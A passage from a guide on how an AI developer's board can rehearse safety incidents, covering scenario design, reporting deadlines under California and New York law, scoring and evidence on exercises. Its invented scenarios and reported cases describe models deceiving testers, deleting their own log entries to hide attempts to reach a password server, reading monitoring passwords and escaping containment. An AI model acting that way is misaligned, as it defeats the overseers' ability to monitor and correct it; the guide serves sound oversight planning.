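FEMA recommends objectives that are specific, measurable and tied to a time limit. In its example, city staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. A board's objective might be for the safety committee to hold a valid meeting within six hours of a notice sent on a Saturday. An objective such as "improve crisis readiness" is useless because no result would count as failing it.

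Three or four decisions are enough for a half-day exercise. Good choices involve powers the board has never used, such as halting a release, and anything that went badly in the last real incident. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, recommends testing escalation triggers, the committee's decision-making and the company's readiness to document both. To test the documentation, planners can ask afterward for a record of what the directors knew and why they decided as they did.

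Brown, a security adviser at Microsoft who sits on several boards, also warns that AI incidents differ from cybersecurity incidents and that rehearsing the wrong kind can leave directors unprepared. He argues that after an AI system causes harm, people will ask the board why the company allowed it to act that way, not whether the board responded quickly. An exercise should therefore cover at least one decision made before the crisis, such as giving the model its access, and who made it.

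A board can rehearse either a sudden crisis or a slow dilemma. A crisis exercise tests notices, quorum and emergency powers. In a slow dilemma, a model's test scores might rise gradually toward a danger threshold over a year while a rival catches up. No single meeting forces a decision, so the exercise shows whether the board ever makes one. Planners can run it as four short meetings, each set three months after the last. A board new to exercises should probably start with a crisis, because the faults are easier to see and fix.

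### Choosing who takes part

Players should have the authority to speak for their part of the organization. The people who plan the exercise should not play, because they know what will happen. For a board, the players would be the safety committee, the board's chair, the chief executive, the heads of safety and security, the general counsel and the company secretary, who usually arranges meetings and keeps the minutes. CISA assumes that planning starts at least three months before the exercise.

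Including the chief executive makes the exercise more realistic, because in most crises the chief executive would control much of the information and carry out the board's orders. Directors also learn how the chief executive reacts when they refuse a request. But the head of safety may speak less freely with the chief executive in the room, and directors can hardly rehearse a dismissal in front of the person they would dismiss. A dismissal is worth rehearsing because OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove Sam Altman in 2023 but no explanation ready for staff. One solution is for the chief executive to join the first stage of the exercise and leave before the last. If the scenario accuses the chief executive of wrongdoing, someone else should play the role throughout.

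An in-house facilitator knows the models and procedures and adds no new risk of a leak, but may hesitate to press the chief executive for an answer. An outsider can press harder but may not notice when an answer makes no technical sense. The committee could hire an outside facilitator and assign a safety researcher to help write the script. It also needs an evaluator to write down who decided what and when, because a facilitator is too busy to do this well.

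It is better to announce the date of a tabletop exercise and keep the scenario secret. Directors are part-time, so half of them would probably miss a surprise half-day session. Someone could also mistake a surprise exercise for a real crisis and call a customer or a journalist, which could cause harm. A board can separately test how it responds without warning by running what FEMA calls a drill, an exercise of a single function. For instance, the company secretary could call every committee member on a Sunday morning and time how long it takes to get enough of them on the line.

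### Six scenarios for an AI developer

| Scenario | Why the decision is hard | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Nobody knows whether the copy is complete, and a public warning may alert the thief | Who may inform outsiders before the facts are clear |
| A model scores above a danger threshold days before launch | A repeat test puts it just below | Whether the committee uses its power to halt |
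| A rival releases a comparable model | The rival seems to have skipped tests that the company needs another month to finish | Whether the board keeps its standard when doing so becomes more expensive |
| A government agency demands an unreleased model without its usual safeguards | The demand is secret and expires in 48 hours, and refusing could cost the company a large contract | Who may see the demand, and whether directors can get independent legal advice |
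| Evidence emerges that a model deceived its testers | It casts doubt on earlier tests, including those of models that customers already use | Whether the committee can withdraw a released model |
| Staff allege that an executive concealed a danger | The accused executive normally briefs the board | Whether directors can investigate without the executives' help |

Planners can check that a scenario is hard enough by describing it to two people who will not take part and asking what they would do. If both give the same answer within a minute, the scenario is too easy. Planners usually fix this by weakening the evidence or making the safe choice more expensive.

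### Writing the injects

FEMA recommends that a scenario be "plausible, realistic, and challenging". Each inject should change what the players know, the consequences of a decision, or who can make it. For larger exercises, FEMA describes a timed list of injects with the action planners expect each one to prompt. A board's planners should take the expected actions from the charter and the reporting policy, so the evaluator can compare what players did with what the rules require. If no document gives an expected action for an inject, the planners have found a gap in the rules before the exercise begins.

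The exercise cannot test whether information reaches the directors if everyone sits in one room and hears each inject at the same time. CISA's format allows the facilitator to give an inject to a single player. A board exercise can go further by putting executives and directors in separate rooms, so that news passes between them only when someone decides to send it. CISA also suggests preparing about half a dozen spare questions, which the players don't see in advance, in case a discussion finishes early.

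An exercise script that describes a real weakness in the company's network would help an attacker who obtained it, and a page that looks like a genuine alert could cause panic if someone forwarded it. Planners should invent the scenario's model, test scores and technical weakness, mark every page as part of an exercise, and collect the papers afterward. They should use the real charter, contact list and procedure for stopping a model, because the exercise is meant to find errors in those. If a scenario needs classified material, only people with clearance can take part, so most boards should use an invented equivalent.

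### Legal deadlines to build into the script

A reporting deadline puts realistic pressure on the players. Planners should check the current law each time, since the rules are new and differ between states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or bodily injury
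- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

The theft of a model therefore does not by itself require a report if nobody has been hurt, though deception can require one even without an injury. The exception for tests does not seem to apply if a model deceives staff during a test of something other than deception, such as its knowledge of biology.

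California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report to the state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so an unfinished investigation is a poor reason to delay it.

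New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a stricter deadline. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Executives therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. The report goes to the state's Department of Financial Services (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and its definition of a critical safety incident includes deception in almost the same words as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New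 York (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would go further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, interprets the FRONTIER Act as requiring a report within 72 hours of unauthorized access to weights, deception or loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to notify the Department of Commerce of certain incidents, according to PYMNTS. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026) also covers serious near misses in which the developer avoided an incident only through circumstances unrelated to its safeguards. A script can include the bills as possible future law, but players should answer under the law in force on the scenario's date.

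### Setting the rules and deciding what to record

Players should know that nobody will grade them individually. FEMA calls for a no-fault environment in which evaluators do not attribute remarks to named people. Without that assurance, a director who has never read the charter will bluff. Players should also use the documents in force that day, even if some clauses are bad. "I would find out" should count as an unanswered question unless the player can name the person to ask and estimate how long it would take. Everyone should know a phrase that stops the exercise if a real incident begins.

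CISA describes a tabletop exercise as stress-free and encourages players to take their time. This works well for people learning a plan, but a board with unlimited time will not find out whether it can reach a decision before a launch. FEMA's guidance also covers games, which can be faster and more stressful, and in which players' decisions can affect later events. A board exercise can borrow from games by having the facilitator advance the scenario whether or not the players are ready.

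Companies often worry that a plaintiff will obtain the record of an exercise and use it against the directors. A lawyer can run the session and claim legal privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. But privilege is uncertain for a rehearsal that the company would have held anyway, and it does not protect the underlying facts. If the exercise reveals that nobody can reach the committee at weekends, plaintiffs can still find that out by questioning witnesses.

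A sensible compromise is to keep a short factual record of what happened in the exercise and what the board will fix, written so that directors would be comfortable with a judge reading it. Legal questions, such as whether the imaginary incident was reportable, can go into a separate memo from counsel. The board doesn't need a transcript, though a company already in litigation may have to preserve any relevant notes.

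Keeping no record of the exercise would probably be a mistake. Jessica Lewis, a securities litigator at WilmerHale, sees Delaware courts moving somewhat toward applying oversight standards in earnest, and Boeing's records of its safety committee's work helped its directors win in 2026. A record is dangerous if it lists a serious weakness that the board then does nothing about, because it resembles a warning that directors ignored.

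### A half-day exercise in eight injects

The following invented exercise is set in March 2027. A developer plans to launch a new model at 10:00 on Thursday, and 600 employees already use it to write code. Each day of delay costs $12 million, of which $9 million is lost sales and $3 million is idle computing power.

The company's safety committee has three members and a quorum of two. Its charter requires the committee's written approval for the launch and lets the chair alone stop a model for up to seven days. A member with a conflict of interest must leave the discussion, but the charter has no rule on whether that member still counts toward the quorum. The reporting policy gives the head of safety 24 hours to notify the committee of a "confirmed" incident.

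Players meet from 9:00 to 13:00. The facilitator explains the rules for 15 minutes, the injects run until about noon, and the last hour is for the debrief. Executives and directors sit in separate rooms.

| Session | Story time | Who receives it | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | Monday 08:00 | Head of safety | The model has deleted entries from its own activity log 14 times. No test was under way. | Whom to tell, and whether to wait for more facts |
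| 9:30 | Monday 14:00 | Head of safety, chief executive | The deletions hid attempts to reach a server that stores passwords. Engineers need until Wednesday to learn whether any succeeded. | Whether staff may keep using the model, and whether to stop the launch |
| 9:50 | Monday 20:00 | General counsel | A junior lawyer asks whether the company must report this to California and New York, and by when. | Who decides, and when the 72 hours began |
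| 10:10 | Tuesday 15:00 | Committee chair | An engineer uses the direct line to send the chair the log entries. | Whether the executives' account, if there was one, left anything out |
| When the chair calls a meeting, or at 10:25 | When the chair calls a meeting, or Tuesday 18:00 | Committee chair | One member is on an expedition and unreachable until Friday evening. The other is a director of the customer that will receive the model first. | Whether the committee has a quorum, and what the chair can do alone |
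| 10:50 | Wednesday 09:00 | Everyone | A rival releases a similar model. The head of sales now puts the cost of delay at $20 million a day. | Whether the higher cost changes the decision |
| 11:10 | Wednesday 16:00 | Everyone | One attempt succeeded. The model read passwords for the monitoring system. Engineers see no sign that it used them but can't rule it out. | Whether any recent monitoring data is reliable |
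| 11:30 | Thursday 07:00 | Everyone | A newspaper will publish the story at 09:00. | Whether to launch, who signs the state reports and who speaks for the company |

The member who is unreachable during the exercise should be the expert the other two rely on to read test results. This makes the exercise harder, and the expert can watch and then comment during the debrief.

The scenario is set so that the New York deadline could fall before or after the launch. If the company had grounds for a reasonable belief as soon as it found the deletions, the 72 hours end at 08:00 on Thursday, two hours before the launch. If it had grounds only after the second inject, they end at 14:00, four hours after the launch. California's 15-day deadline falls well after the launch in either case. For a large developer, New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, the cost of two hours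 of delay at the original rate, so it would do little to deter an executive who cared only about money.

### Scoring the exercise

The evaluator measures time in scenario hours, starting from the first inject. Players estimate how long each step would take, and the facilitator advances the clock by that amount. People tend to underestimate, so it helps to have timings from the company's past incidents at hand.

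| Measure | Target | Poor result | Good result | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours until the committee is told | 12 | 31 | 3 | Escalation trigger in the reporting policy |
| Hours to a decision on the launch | 24 | 70 | 9 | Charter's rules on emergency powers and urgent meetings |
| Decisions taken without authority | 0 | 3 | 0 | Charter's approval, quorum and recusal clauses; the incident plan |
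| Questions nobody could answer | None set for a first exercise | 11 | 4 | Whichever document should contain the answer |

In the poor run, the head of safety waits for engineers to confirm the incident, as the policy allows. The chair first hears of it from the engineer on Tuesday afternoon, 31 hours after the discovery. Replacing "confirmed" with "suspected" in the reporting policy would fix the delay.

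Suppose the chair in an exercise spends a day and a half trying to assemble the committee, unaware that the charter would let her stop the model herself. She needs a one-page summary of her powers rather than a rewritten charter, because the clause that gives her this power is sound in this case.

Meanwhile, the players make three decisions without authority. The chief executive promises the first customer that the model will arrive on Thursday, although the committee has not approved it. The charter could forbid such promises or require contracts to make the date conditional on approval. The general counsel decides alone that the incident is not reportable, although the company's incident plan requires the head of safety to agree. This breach would be harder to miss if the committee had to see every decision not to report. At 06:00 on Thursday, the chair and the conflicted member approve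 the launch by telephone. The member should have left the discussion, so the charter needs to provide for an alternate and say whether a recused member counts toward the quorum.

In the good run, the head of safety calls the chair three hours after the discovery. At 17:00 on Monday, the chair orders a seven-day stop to the launch and to employees' use of the model. The quorum problem becomes less urgent because the missing member returns on Friday and the order lasts until the following Monday. The order delays the launch by at least four days and seven hours, which costs about $86 million at the higher daily rate. The chair keeps the order in force after the rival's release. The company files a short report with New York on Wednesday and amends it later.

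An exercise can score well even when a clause in the policy is flawed. The head of safety called early although the policy did not require it, so a successor who was more hesitant to call might produce the poor result under the same rules. Scoring also starts when the head of safety already knows about the problem, so it would miss the kind of delay among staff that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Planners can test that earlier step by giving the first inject to an engineer.

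None of the four numbers measures whether the decision was wise. A committee could hear about a problem within an hour and promptly approve a dangerous release. The facilitator can partly compensate for this by asking each director to write down the strongest argument against the decision they supported, and having an outside expert read the answers. Brown's question about who let a model with 600 users edit its own logs also belongs here.

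The board should separately measure how much cost each director would accept for safety. Before any discussion, each director writes down the longest launch delay they would accept if each day cost $12 million, and then if each day cost $20 million. Suppose one director's answer falls from ten days to six. Both delays cost $120 million, so this director seems to have a fixed budget for safety. Another might stay at ten days because the engineers need ten days, and a third might drop to zero. The board should discuss these differences before it faces a real decision close to a launch date.

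### The debrief, the fixes and the next exercise

The debrief should start immediately, while people remember what confused them. FEMA separates reconstructing events from looking for their causes, and boards should do the same. Players should first agree on who knew what at each hour, and only then discuss why. Otherwise the group tends to accept the most senior person's explanation as what happened.

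The board should keep asking why until it reaches a cause it can change. The committee heard late because the head of safety waited. She waited because the policy covers only confirmed incidents, perhaps to avoid false alarms. If the board stopped at the first answer, it would tell her to report sooner but would not change the policy.

Each fix needs one owner and a date. After the poor run, the list might include:

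- The general counsel changes "confirmed" to "suspected" in the reporting policy within 30 days.
- The board names an alternate committee member and amends the quorum rule at its next meeting.
- The company secretary gives every committee member a summary of their powers and an emergency contact list within a week.
- The head of security measures how long it takes to cut off all 600 users, and reports the result within two weeks.

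CISA (2023) provides a template for the after-action report and improvement plan that record such findings. The committee should review the unfinished fixes at every meeting until none remain, and someone other than the person responsible for each fix should check that it works. Six months later, the board can use a different scenario to repeat the part that went badly. A full exercise every year and a short telephone drill every quarter would be reasonable for most developers. Scores from different exercises are comparable only if the scenarios are about equally hard.

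### How exercises go wrong

Planners are most often tempted to write a scenario with an easy answer. If the model is plainly dangerous and a pause costs nothing, every director will vote to pause and be reassured. It helps to state the daily cost of a pause and include evidence that reasonable people could read either way. Planners should sometimes make the alarm a false one, so that directors also practise lifting a pause and don't learn that pausing is always right.

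The board needs executives' help with the details of the script because they know the company best. But executives have reasons to avoid a story in which the chief executive withholds information or the safety team gets overruled, and they may tell colleagues what to expect. The committee should therefore choose the scenario, have one director who won't play approve the final script, and keep it from everyone who will. If an executive objects that an event in the script is unrealistic, the planners can ask for evidence from past incidents before they remove it.

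Many exercises fail because people return to their normal work afterward and nobody changes the charter. The board is then left with a written list of its own weaknesses and no benefit from the effort. Before agreeing to a date, the committee can reserve time for fixes at the two meetings after the exercise. If it can't find that time, it should hold a smaller exercise that tests one decision.

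## What is known about whether board exercises work

No public evidence shows that a tabletop exercise has helped an AI developer's board handle a safety problem, and it is unclear whether any large developer's board has held one. Developers have planned drills for staff, and researchers have run games about AI for other groups. Hospitals, public health agencies and banks have used exercises for decades. Their experience suggests that exercises are good at finding faults, but there is much less evidence that they improve how people respond in a real crisis.

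### What developers say they rehearse

No large AI developer appears to have announced that its directors rehearse safety or security crises. The closest public commitments cover the company as a whole. For example, Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy to run exercises to prepare for incidents such as a breach involving model weights or a need to pause training. It did not mention directors, set a frequency or promise to publish the findings.

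In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which parts of an emergency response they had in place. The options included at least one full live drill in the past 12 months, and a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. A company could truthfully tick both if its engineers had practised but its directors did not know the plan existed. Anthropic's written comment on the question only referred readers to its scaling policy and its Transparency Hub.

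The survey's option on withdrawing a model is more useful because it specifies a result. A company can tick it only if it can roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this in the past year, including for models that only staff use. A safety committee could ask when that test took place and how long it took.

OpenAI's directors could rehearse the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the plan, which sets out how staff judge an incident's severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The description does not mention telling directors. The framework also makes the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for overseeing systemic risk under EU rules. A serious incident could therefore concern the boards of the foundation, the operating company and the Irish subsidiary. An exercise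 would show whether staff know which board to call first.

### The drills OpenAI planned and then dropped

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023, a month after its board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would call for "safety drills" at least once a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them. The drills were meant to give the organization "muscle memory" by working out good default responses to foreseeable emergencies, and to address how to test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

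A board would want to test the same thing, but the draft gave directors no part in the drills, only the power to overrule the chief executive's decisions about them.

The draft ended with two scenarios that could have served as scripts for a board exercise. In one, staff forecast that a model will reach the "critical" level of cyber risk within six months, once its training finishes. The advisory group and the chief executive agree to stop training until safeguards are ready, and the board does not overrule them. In the other, about a highly persuasive model, everyone agrees again. Neither scenario includes an executive who wants to go ahead, so neither would have tested directors when their oversight matters most.

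OpenAI faced a version of the cyber scenario in August 2026, as GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not specified them. A drill could have made directors decide in advance what "halt" covers and who may lift the halt.

By then OpenAI had dropped the drills. The change log of the April 2025 edition lists a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards, which OpenAI considered more durable. That edition also omits the draft's monthly risk report, which staff would have sent to the board without being asked. It is unclear whether OpenAI held any drills before the change. The reported breakup of the Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes according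 to Constantin, cannot explain the change because it came more than a year later.

OpenAI's reason for the change has some merit, because a yearly drill goes out of date when a company releases models every few months, and continuous attacks produce results that staff can compare over time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models now try to reach the live internet, escape their restrictions and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

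These attacks test whether the containment holds, but not what people do when it fails. More frequent attacks before the Hugging Face incident might have exposed the technical weakness sooner, but they would not have shown that staff's early warning had stopped partway up the company.

OpenAI has since adopted the kind of default response the drills were meant to produce. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

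If that rule applied to the research model that reached the internet in September, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. An unannounced drill in August might have revealed the same kind of delay without a real breach.

### Who has played games about AI

Several groups have run exercises about AI, but there is no sign that a developer's directors took part as a board in any of them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises in 2024. The first, in June, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to practise responding to a security incident involving AI. The second took place in September. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government can share information about such incidents. It is unclear whether the playbook has made anyone respond faster.

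The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs games in which players act as governments, AI companies and AI systems. It held about 25 before publishing its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and used them to help write it. Games like these are good for discovering consequences that a lone author would miss, but they don't show whether a particular company's directors could reach one another on a weekend.

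The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. It reports that races to build AI were destabilizing, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their countries.

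A pattern that recurs across 43 games is more convincing than one seen in a single game, but players respond to the rules as well as to each other. If the rules make racing dangerous, players will conclude that it is, however many times they play. The lessons also come from the facilitators' own observations, so they are more useful as ideas to investigate than as measurements.

RAND, an American research organization, ran a game in Europe that is more useful to a board. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about cyberattacks assisted by an AI model. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safety constraints. Players then lost the leverage they had held in the first turn.

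Players made decisions for governments, but directors would recognize two of the problems that dominated discussion. Players struggled to define when attacks had gone from a routine problem to a national crisis, much as boards struggle to define an escalation trigger. Players also found it hard to act against the developer, because that meant admitting the state had governed it badly. Directors who have publicly praised a chief executive face a similar embarrassment if they have to overrule that executive.

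*Board-Level AI Crisis Preparedness Dinner* describes an event at which company directors discussed crisis scenarios about companies' use of AI. The Northern California chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) held the event, and advisers from a law firm, an insurance broker, a communications firm and a digital consultancy led the discussion. The published takeaways are general advice, such as making sure management has protocols for communicating in a crisis. Directors from different companies can learn from such an event, but they cannot use it to test a charter or reporting line because they do not share one.

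### What other fields have measured

Research on exercises in hospitals and public health mostly measures how prepared participants feel. Researchers ask people to rate their confidence or knowledge before and after an exercise, and the ratings usually rise. This is weak evidence, because people tend to be generous when rating an exercise they have just spent time on. Without a comparison group, researchers also can't separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of the reading participants did beforehand. Some studies test knowledge directly, which is better, but few follow participants into a real emergency.

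Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016, is a useful example because a real pandemic followed. Ministers and officials took part, and the official report concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived just over three years later, the government had not finished many of the improvements the exercise had prompted. Cygnus had also focused on coping with large numbers of sick people, so it did not prepare ministers for lockdowns or mass testing.

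Exercises can reveal faults in how organizations coordinate. In November 2013, British banks and regulators rehearsed their response to a cyberattack in an exercise called Waking Shark II. The Bank of England reported that no single body was coordinating communication across the industry, a fault no bank could have discovered by rehearsing alone. An AI developer's board could look for similar faults by inviting someone from another organization to play the victim of an attack by the developer's own AI agents, and seeing whom that person manages to reach.

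Brown argues that exercises can reveal gaps in escalation and clarify who has the authority to decide. The Cygnus and Waking Shark II exercises support the claim about gaps. It is much harder to establish whether directors perform better afterward, even if exercises help a great deal.

As a hypothetical example, suppose boards that have never rehearsed handle half of serious incidents well, and boards that have rehearsed handle three-quarters well. Researchers would need about 58 incidents from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If six developers each had two such incidents a year, collecting all 116 would take almost ten years. Even then, rehearsal might not explain the difference, because the boards that chose to rehearse might have been better run from the start.

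Researchers could get a partial answer much sooner by studying mock committees. They could recruit experienced directors, form them into committees of three, and randomly choose half of the committees to do a rehearsal. Six months later, every committee would face a new scenario, and judges who did not know which committees had rehearsed would score each one's performance. This would show only whether rehearsal makes directors better at exercises. But if rehearsal did not do even that, boards would have good reason to spend the time on something else.

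### Objections to relying on exercises

The most serious objection is that players know the crisis is invented. A director who votes to delay an imaginary launch does not have to face angry investors or a chief executive who threatens to resign. A board that halts every dangerous model in exercises could therefore still fail to halt any real ones.

This is a good reason not to treat an exercise as proof of a board's resolve, but a weaker reason not to hold one, because boards also fail for other reasons, such as poor preparation. OpenAI's directors were resolute when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but they were badly prepared.

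A board can also give an exercise some real consequences. The chair can announce beforehand that any power directors grant during the exercise will come before the next board meeting as a proposal. For example, if directors let the head of security stop a training run in the exercise, they will have to vote on giving that person the same power in reality. Some directors will play more cautiously as a result, and it is useful to learn which ones and why.

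Another worry is that a company may hold an exercise mainly to show that it has done so. A record of the exercise could help directors in court even if the scenario was easy. Executives can also mention the exercise to regulators and investors, who cannot check its quality. The usual evidence that an exercise went well is a survey asking participants whether they found it valuable, and a pleasant session with an easy scenario would probably score highly.

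Directors can reduce this temptation by publishing the exercise's date, how many directors took part, how many faults it found, and how many remained unfixed six months later. None of these facts would help an attacker. Publishing the number of faults might tempt a company to choose an easier scenario and find fewer, so a report of no faults is a reason for suspicion. The share of faults fixed is harder to manipulate if someone outside management keeps the list.

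Exercises may also give directors false confidence. A board that does well in an exercise about a stolen model may assume it is ready for a model that deceives its testers, although the two situations require different knowledge. Directors can reduce this risk by recording exactly which decisions and clauses an exercise tested, so that nobody later describes the board as generally prepared.

### Tests that need less pretending

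Several other tests avoid some of these problems because the people involved are doing their real jobs or reviewing something that really happened.

The simplest test is an unannounced check of the channel that carries urgent safety concerns to directors. With the committee chair's approval, an outside firm sends a realistic but harmless report through the channel, then measures how long it takes to reach a director and what information is lost along the way. The chair needs to be easy to reach throughout, so that the test stops before anyone alerts a customer or the government. Staff should know that these checks happen a few times a year, but not when. If checks are too frequent, people may start to assume that a real report is another test.

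A few successes don't prove that the line is reliable. The figures below show the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, if each check is independent and the line has worked every time.

| Checks passed in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4, or one a quarter for a year | 53 percent |
| 12, or one a month for a year | 22 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |

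A single failure, however, is enough to show the board that something needs fixing, so the checks are much better at finding a broken reporting line than at confirming that one works. They also start after someone has decided to send a report, so they cannot measure how many worried employees stay silent.

A traced review of a near miss can cover that earlier stage. The reviewer first uses messages and logs to establish who noticed the event, whom they told and when each person acted. The reviewer interviews people afterward, because their memories tend to shift to fit the outcome. The reviewer then compares when the company's rules required someone to tell the board with when the board heard.

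At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first warning signs in late May and the company's statement on 21 July that it was briefing its Safety and Security Committee. If the committee did not hear earlier, a review tracing the warning's path to it could show which steps took most of that time. OpenAI's governance framework makes such reviews optional, providing only that the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". A committee could require one after every serious near miss and choose the reviewer itself.

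Hindsight is the main weakness of a traced review. The reviewer knows which warning turned out to matter, but staff at the time saw it among many that didn't. A fairer design would give the reviewer several alerts from the same weeks, with the outcomes removed, and ask which should have gone to the board. If the reviewer can't pick out the important one either, the company needs better evidence about alerts more than it needs stricter rules for staff.

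A board can also test whether an order to halt training works. The committee's chair orders a halt to a harmless training run without warning, and an observer records when the last process ends. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for staff would be a natural standard for the technical part. The interruption wastes some computing power, but pausing one run for an hour would waste little compared with OpenAI's monitoring, which the company estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The test would also show whether the chair knows whom to call, which a tabletop exercise would not.

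In reverse stress testing, a method from banking, a bank assumes that its business has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. In an ordinary stress test, the bank chooses a shock, such as a recession, and calculates whether it would survive. Planners tend to choose shocks they consider plausible, so ordinary tests leave out the ones they have not taken seriously. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010, after a financial crisis that many banks' ordinary tests had not prepared them for.

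A safety committee could begin with an invented newspaper report that someone stole the company's most capable model three weeks ago, and assume that the directors learn of it from the article. For that to happen, several things must have gone wrong:

1. The monitoring system raised no alert, or someone dismissed the alert.
2. The head of security knew or suspected, but did not tell the committee.
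3. Nobody else who knew used the direct line to the board.

The committee then checks how many of these conditions already exist. The first is partly true if the monitoring system does not cover one of the places where the company stores the model, and the second is partly true if the reporting policy applies only to confirmed thefts. Directors can look up both facts without acting out a scenario.

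A reverse stress test can still miss causes of failure that no participant thinks of. The method's record in banking is hard to judge because bank failures are rare and most test results are confidential. But a test needs only a few hours and a whiteboard. A board that has never tested its oversight could start with a reverse stress test and one traced review, then use the weaknesses they uncover to choose the scenario for its first tabletop exercise.
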